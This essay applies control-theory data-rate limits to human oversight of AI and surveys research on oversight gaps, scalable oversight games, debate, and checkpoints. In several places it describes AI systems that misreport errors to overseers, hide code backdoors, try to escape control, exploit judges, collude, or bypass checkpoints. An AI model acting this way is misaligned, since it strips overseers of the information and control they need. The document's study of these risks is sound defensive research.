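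Reporting every variable with 16 bits of precision would take 16,000 bits per step, but the threshold is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits per step, the same as for a plant with a single variable. The controller needs no information about the other 999 modes. Even if a disturbance of size 1 reaches one of them at every step, its error never exceeds 10.

| Plant with 1,000 modes | Threshold (bits per step) |
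|---|---|
| All modes shrink | 0 |
| One grows by 50 percent per step | 0.58 |
| All grow by 1 percent per step | 14.4 |
| All grow by 50 percent per step | 585 |

Complexity alone therefore does not make a system impossible to stabilize. An overseer may be unable to follow most of what a system does and still keep it stable, if the part it cannot follow is stable without control. But the theorem assumes that the designer already knows which combination of the 1,000 variables makes up the unstable mode. The count therefore leaves out the considerable work of discovering that combination and building a sensor to measure it.

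Watching without intervening doesn't reduce the information an overseer needs, either. *Control Capacity* notes that data-rate theorems usually come in pairs, one about controlling a plant and one about estimating its state while nobody controls it. In the example, tracking the unstable mode without controlling it also takes at least 0.58 bits per step.

### What grows, and how fast?

There is a threshold only if errors multiply, and many mistakes by AI systems don't. A wrong date in a summary remains one wrong date, and a system that overpays every supplier by the same amount each week loses no more in the tenth week than in the first. Other mistakes can multiply, such as faulty code that other programs copy or a stolen password that gives access to more passwords.

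Real growth of this kind eventually stops. If a fault starts in 10 of a company's 100,000 files and doubles every day, it reaches all of them in about two weeks and can't spread further. In the theorem's terms, the state has stayed within limits, but the company has lost everything it wanted to protect. The theorem is therefore useful for the early days, when the fault is small and growing freely.

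### Illustration: an error that doubles every day

Suppose this fault is the only thing in the company that grows by itself. It doubles every day, so the threshold is one bit per day, and the overseer needs slightly more than that to cope with disturbances. This example is also invented.

Zheng and Meister estimate that reading English conveys at least 28 bits per second. At that speed, a person takes in one bit, the daily minimum for a fault that doubles every day, in about 0.04 seconds. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, it takes less than four seconds. Reading speed would set the limit only if there were a great many separate faults, since eight hours of reading conveys about 800,000 bits, the minimum for about 800,000 independent faults that each double daily.

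Two other problems, irrelevant reports and delay, are likely to matter much sooner. If the daily reports don't mention the affected files, the overseer can read all day and learn nothing about the fault. If a report is a week old, the fault it describes has since grown 128-fold, from 10 files to 1,280. The delay doesn't change the minimum rate of one bit a day, but it leaves people with far more to repair.

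Delay is even worse if some of the damage is permanent. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) centers its model on this problem. It treats an AI system's operating loop as a Shannon receiver with a deadline. The receiver must turn uncertain observations into commitments, some of them irreversible, and needs time to check them first. The data-rate theorem has no such deadlines, and it assumes the controller can make corrections of any size, so no error is too large to undo.

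### Who writes the reports?

In the data-rate theorem, the designer chooses both the encoder and the controller, and the encoder sends whatever will help the controller most. An AI system that describes its own work to its overseers is in the position of the encoder, but it may not send the information that would help them most.

Honest mistakes increase the reporting an overseer needs by a calculable amount. If a reporter answers yes-or-no questions and gets 11 percent of them wrong at random, each answer carries half a bit. An overseer of the plant with a = 2 then needs at least two answers per step instead of one. A dishonest reporter can choose when to give wrong answers, telling the truth when little is at stake and lying about the error that is growing. If it always reports that all is well, the reports carry no information about the fault, however long they are.

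The theorem does allow for an opponent who chooses every disturbance, as long as the disturbances have a maximum size. A controller with enough information can then still keep the state within limits. An AI system that pushed against its overseers with limited force would fit this version. Control over the reports is a different power, because it lets the system take away the information that the overseers would use to push back.

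A lack of cooperation can only increase the information rate an overseer needs. The minimum rate assumes the best possible encoder, so it remains a valid lower limit when the encoder is worse, but it may be far too low to be useful in practice.

Overseers can avoid relying on the AI system's account by using sensors that it doesn't control, such as network logs or bank records. Li and Lu's whole framework requires a related kind of independence, in which the supervisors' input lies outside what the AI system is optimizing. They compare this to the safety engineering rule that a safety device must be separate from the machine it guards. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, broke this rule by moving a safety interlock into the machine's own software, and the interlock failed. Independent sensors solve only part of the problem, since they can show what a system has done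 but not always why.

### Does the plant stay the same?

The theorem's eigenvalues are fixed and the designer knows them. Developers, by contrast, keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones.

A growth factor that changes in a known way is easy to include. At each step, the number of bits the controller needs is the base-2 logarithm of the current factor. Suppose the factor starts at 1.5 and rises by 10 percent per step. The controller then needs 0.58 bits at first and about 0.14 more at each step, so one that receives two bits per step falls short from the eleventh step onwards. Because the information needed rises linearly even though the growth factor rises exponentially, an overseer whose information rate rose by 0.14 bits at every step could keep up.

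A more capable system may have a lower growth factor, because it may make fewer mistakes that spread, or find and repair them itself. But it may also hide its mistakes better or reach more computers. Which of these effects is larger has to be measured.

Unpredictable changes are more serious, because uncertainty about the growth factor raises the required data rate and can make stability impossible at any data rate. Corrections are also uncertain, because retraining an AI system to remove one fault can have side effects. If those effects are random and large enough, the uncertainty threshold applies, and even perfect knowledge of the state isn't enough to stabilize the system. An overseer who sees the fault clearly but can't predict what a repair will do would benefit more from experiments on a copy of the system than from faster reports.

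### What a minimum can prove

The data-rate theorem can show that an overseer will fail, but not that a particular overseer will succeed. If an overseer receives half a bit a day about a fault that doubles daily, and the theorem's conditions hold, control will fail. At two bits a day, the theorem guarantees only that some scheme would work. That scheme may need a cooperative encoder, an exact model of the plant and corrections of any size, all of which a real committee may lack.

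Anyone who wants to prove that people can't oversee an AI system has to establish a lower limit on how fast its errors multiply and an upper limit on all the information that reaches the overseers, including what they learn from their tools, from the timing of events and from receiving no message. Counting the words a person can read in a day doesn't give this upper limit, because a good monitor can compress a million events into the one bit the overseers need.

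Even then, the proof would cover only the conditions it assumed. Overseers who get less information than the minimum can look for more or try to slow the growth. If they isolate the affected computers and the fault stops spreading, its growth factor drops from 2 to 1, and the minimum falls from one bit a day to zero.

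## Are overseers of AI keeping up, and what extends their capacity?

Existing measurements of AI oversight cover quantities such as how much work AI produces and how often a weaker judge can tell whether a stronger system is right. These are related to the growth rate and information rate that the data-rate theorem requires, but they don't directly give either one.

### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research and development needs and the oversight people achieve. Oversight capacity is a separate quantity, because an organization may not use all of it. Suppose a company's AI systems produce work that needs 1,000 hours of review a week, and its staff could spend 800 hours on review but spend only 500. The gap is 500 hours, of which 200 come from a shortage of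 capacity and 300 from unused capacity.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI systems work faster than people and so produce more to review, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the familiarity they need to spot mistakes. On the other hand, automation frees researchers' time for review, and AI systems leave far more detailed logs than human workers do. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking automation and its effects. These five bear most directly on oversight:

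| Indicator | What it would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staged sabotage | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's safeguards catch | Tests in a sealed-off copy of the system may be unrealistic |
| Reviews of past work | Share of AI-produced work with defects, at each level of oversight | Tracking each piece of work and its review |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend on oversight | Privacy |
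| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Deciding what counts as an attempt |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Keeping the lists up to date |

Reviews of past work come closest to measuring the gap itself, but they would take companies the most effort. None of the five tracks how fast errors multiply, so even a company with a small gap could lose control of a single fault that spreads.

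### How much work AI produces

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025. Developers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that engineers increasingly supervise teams of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

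These percentages don't show how much code people have to review or how closely developers read it before accepting it. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the amount of AI-generated code at Google tripled if total output stayed the same, but grew ninefold if people kept writing as much as before and AI's code was added to theirs.

AI's share of research is harder to count. In November 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This matters for the analogy because a flaw in one model could affect the successor it helps build. A faster release schedule doesn't show whether such flaws grow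 or shrink from one model to the next.

### What people see when they supervise agents

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor. *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on Passi and Singh's fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, shows how monitoring can go wrong even with cooperative systems. It describes a computational biology lab whose scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

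In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted error, and checking them could not have revealed the shortcut. The scientists discovered it only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

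A well-chosen check can reveal a lot with little effort. In another task, the agent had to determine from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even when every label is off by one frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages if one counts from zero and the other from one. In control terms, the plot is a good sensor for errors that disrupt the alternation but a very poor one for small shifts in timing.

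A complete record of what AI agents did does not replace a good measure of whether they did it correctly. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Most of those words would not help a reader judge whether the answer was right.

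Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and enough time to intervene. A controller similarly needs a model of the plant, sensors, actuators and a short enough delay. In the agent systems they observed, developers had put most effort into features for intervening, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and less into helping people understand what they were approving. The fieldwork is good evidence of how oversight fails, but it doesn't show how often. The scientists were also testing agents and examining the results afterwards, which gave them more time than someone supervising an agent while it works.

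Overseers may also get worse at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay able to check a task by doing it themselves, and that AI now does it for them. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated system misled them, although they had the information to catch the mistake. Loss of skill could plausibly cause the erosion that Li and Lu assume in their model of supervision. But the pilots' errors show misplaced trust in automation rather than a loss of skill, which could be measured only by testing the same overseers over time.

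### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances depend on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player's chance of winning is

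1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A player rated 400 points below the opponent in a game therefore wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, and compared these with its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

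| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. As the gap in ability widens, success in Debate approaches 50 percent, and in the other games it falls further below the figures in the table. The decline is gradual, but the formula guarantees a smooth curve for any single contest, so the experiment could not have shown a point at which oversight suddenly stops working.

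The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer is 1,000 points less capable than the system it checks, but the game gives overseers a 600-point advantage over equally capable opponents. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, the overseer has a 400-point disadvantage and succeeds 9 percent of the time. With five stages of 200 points, each overseer has a 400-point advantage and succeeds 91 percent of the time, and all five succeed 62 percent of the time. If the game instead gives the advantage to equally capable opponents, adding stages lowers the chance of success.

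Staged oversight takes more work because developers have to build and check every model in the chain, and one untrustworthy model can compromise all the later stages. Engels and colleagues warn that errors at different stages may be related, in which case multiplying the success rates gives the wrong overall rate. They also told the models to behave deceptively, and many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing types of oversight than for predicting how often oversight will fail in practice.

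Engels and colleagues point out that overseers can also lose control because risk accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round carries an independent 10 percent risk of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds. This could happen even if the overseers never fell below an information threshold.

### When AI assistants help a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later examined what makes debate useful by having a weaker model judge a strong model's solutions to programming and logic problems. The solver defended its answer in both versions of the experiment, and in one of them a critic as capable as the solver also gave an opinion. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other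 two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. This fits the view of an overseer as a controller with limited information. A second sensor is useful only if it detects something the first one misses and the controller uses its signal. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement, so one extra opinion per answer provides most of the benefit. The rule about when a critic helps is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings and needs testing on more models.

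People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analyzed 507 decisions by human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong model, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not really change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after) when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many human errors arose because such an adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

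The improvement is real, but the judges still provide little information. If their errors were random, a judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time would provide less than 0.02 bits per question. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, or about 0.07 bits, by combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote. Keeping up with a fault that doubles every day would take at least 15 such votes a day. These figures are low partly by design, because the topics were unfamiliar and about half of the judges began with a false belief about them.

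Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. Copies of one AI judge can share the same weakness, as copies of one flight controller can. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse panels, they did so more often when they were wrong.

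The best help also depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The collaborative method makes the judge rely more on the advisers' honesty. If both advisers make the same mistake or work together to deceive, the judge sees only that they agree.

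### Training a strong model with a weak one

Overseers can also use a weak supervisor before a system goes into use. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples and trained a stronger one on those labels, including the wrong ones. The stronger model usually outperformed its supervisor. GPT-4, trained with an adjusted method on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weak models can, in principle, supervise strong ones.

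Researchers have since given the weak supervisor more help. One group trained strong models to write solutions that a small model could check. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a weaker judge's verdicts improved debaters' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another study that year, training with debate led to less reward hacking than training with ordinary feedback from an AI model.

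A weak supervisor can produce a stronger student without violating Ashby's law, because the supervisor only has to choose among abilities that the student has already acquired from other data. Suppose the student knows 1,024 possible rules for a task, one of which is right, and 80 percent of the supervisor's labels are correct. If the errors are random, each label carries about 0.28 bits, so the student needs at least about 36 labels to identify the right rule. It can then follow that rule every time and be correct more often than the supervisor.

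Someone who uses the law to argue that weak overseers will fail can still object that the supervisor cannot confirm which rule the student learned. The objection is strongest when the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. If the supervisor always mislabels one type of case, the rule "answer as the supervisor would" fits the labels better than the right rule does. Labels from a weak model are cheap, but developers who use them depend on the student not learning to imitate the supervisor's mistakes.

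### Filtering and escalation

An organization can also reduce the number of judgements that people have to make, as Stafford Beer proposed with his variety engineering. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, state this as a condition for companies that run many AI agents:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

Human variety is the range of situations the staff can deal with, and G is the factor by which their tools multiply it. Software can handle routine cases, for example, and an AI system can investigate unusual ones and send staff only those that need a decision. The most serious alarms go straight to a senior person. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment. If agents produce 10,000 different situations in the busiest hour and the staff can deal with 50, G must be at least 200.

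Adding agents can raise the required gain quickly, because agents that share memory and tools affect one another. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780. If most problems come from these pairs, a company that doubles its number of agents needs about four times the gain. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that companies that make agents easier to deploy must improve their oversight tools at the same time.

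They also express the law of requisite variety in terms of entropy:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where O stands for the oversight system and A for the agents' behavior. This version can't serve as a test. Its right side is the mutual information between the two, which can never be greater than H(O), so even a useless overseer satisfies it. The condition with G can fail, but a company can apply it only after deciding which differences in the agents' behavior matter.

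Filtering can save reviewers a great deal of work. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them faulty, and a filter flags nine of the ten faults along with 2 percent of the sound actions. People then review about 209 actions instead of 10,000, and one fault a day gets through. Whether the filter catches that fault later depends on why it missed it. If the filter has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the fault each day, a fault that doubles daily has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unflagged for three days. If the filter can't detect that type of fault, it will miss it every day. People then can't assume that all is well when nothing is flagged, just as they can't when an event-triggered system may lose messages.

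Random checks can reveal such a blind spot, and they work best on faults that spread. If the missed fault doubles daily, it affects 128 of the day's actions after a week. A reviewer who examines 100 unflagged actions at random that day has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one affected action. The checks increase the review work by about half, and they help only if the reviewer can recognize the fault.

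Telukunta and colleagues used public evidence to score 35 deployments of AI agents and placed all of them in the lowest band of their own scale. Companies may have safeguards that they don't publish, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they oversee their agents. The European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report the delay in *Regulating AI Agents* and argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because companies intend agents to work largely without people.

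### Slowing the system down

Overseers who can't work faster can slow the AI system down. If errors grow by half with every action, cutting the system from 100 actions a day to 10 lowers the minimum information needed to keep it stable from 58 bits a day to 5.8.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026), Luuk simulated how delays affect agents of different ability. The agents searched for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. Most hypotheses led nowhere, and some became available only after earlier successes. The "regular" agent chose the best available hypothesis 10 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random. The "superintelligent" agent chose the best one 90 percent of the time. Luuk then added checkpoints, which made ten hypotheses that many others depended on take 20 times as long to test.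 The table shows the average time the agents took to finish in a purely digital setting.

| Agent | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 90 | 146 | 1.6 times |
| Superintelligent | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times |

Luuk concludes that checkpoints slow the most capable agents disproportionately, which is true relative to their original speeds. But the superintelligent agent lost only 41 units of time, while the regular agent lost 56, and the superintelligent agent still finished almost three times as fast. In a setting where each test took 100 times as long, like a physical experiment, and checkpoints made tests take five times longer still, the agents slowed by factors of 1.9 and 1.15.

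The simulated checkpoints only cause delay. Nobody reviews or refuses requests, and the agents can't bypass the checkpoints. The simulation therefore shows how much time a checkpoint could give overseers, but not whether they would use it well. Luuk acknowledges that an agent in a purely digital setting might bypass a checkpoint before anyone responds, and recommends physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions. Companies have a reason to weaken these safeguards because they slow work down. The safeguards also depend on the people who give approval, whose judgement may get worse if they approve nearly everything.

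### How many errors does one error cause?

When agents share memory and tools, one agent's error can cause errors in others. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta and colleagues use k for the average number of further errors that each error causes, which closely resembles the growth factor in the data-rate theorem. If k is 0.8, a single error leads to an average of five in total, counting the first, before the chain dies out. If k is 1.5, it leads to an average of about 58 new errors in the tenth round alone, unless someone intervenes.

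They recommend keeping k below 1 even under the heaviest load, and estimating it by replaying real work through a simulation of the whole network of agents. If k is above 1, a rough version of the data-rate theorem suggests that overseers need at least log₂ k bits per round. Comparing this minimum with the information overseers actually receive would show whether they fall short of it.

No study found so far measures a stability threshold for AI oversight. Engels, Elasky, Carro and their colleagues measured how often an overseer wins a game or reaches the right verdict, and Luuk measured how long a simulated agent takes to finish its search. None of them tracked how an uncorrected error spreads through later work.
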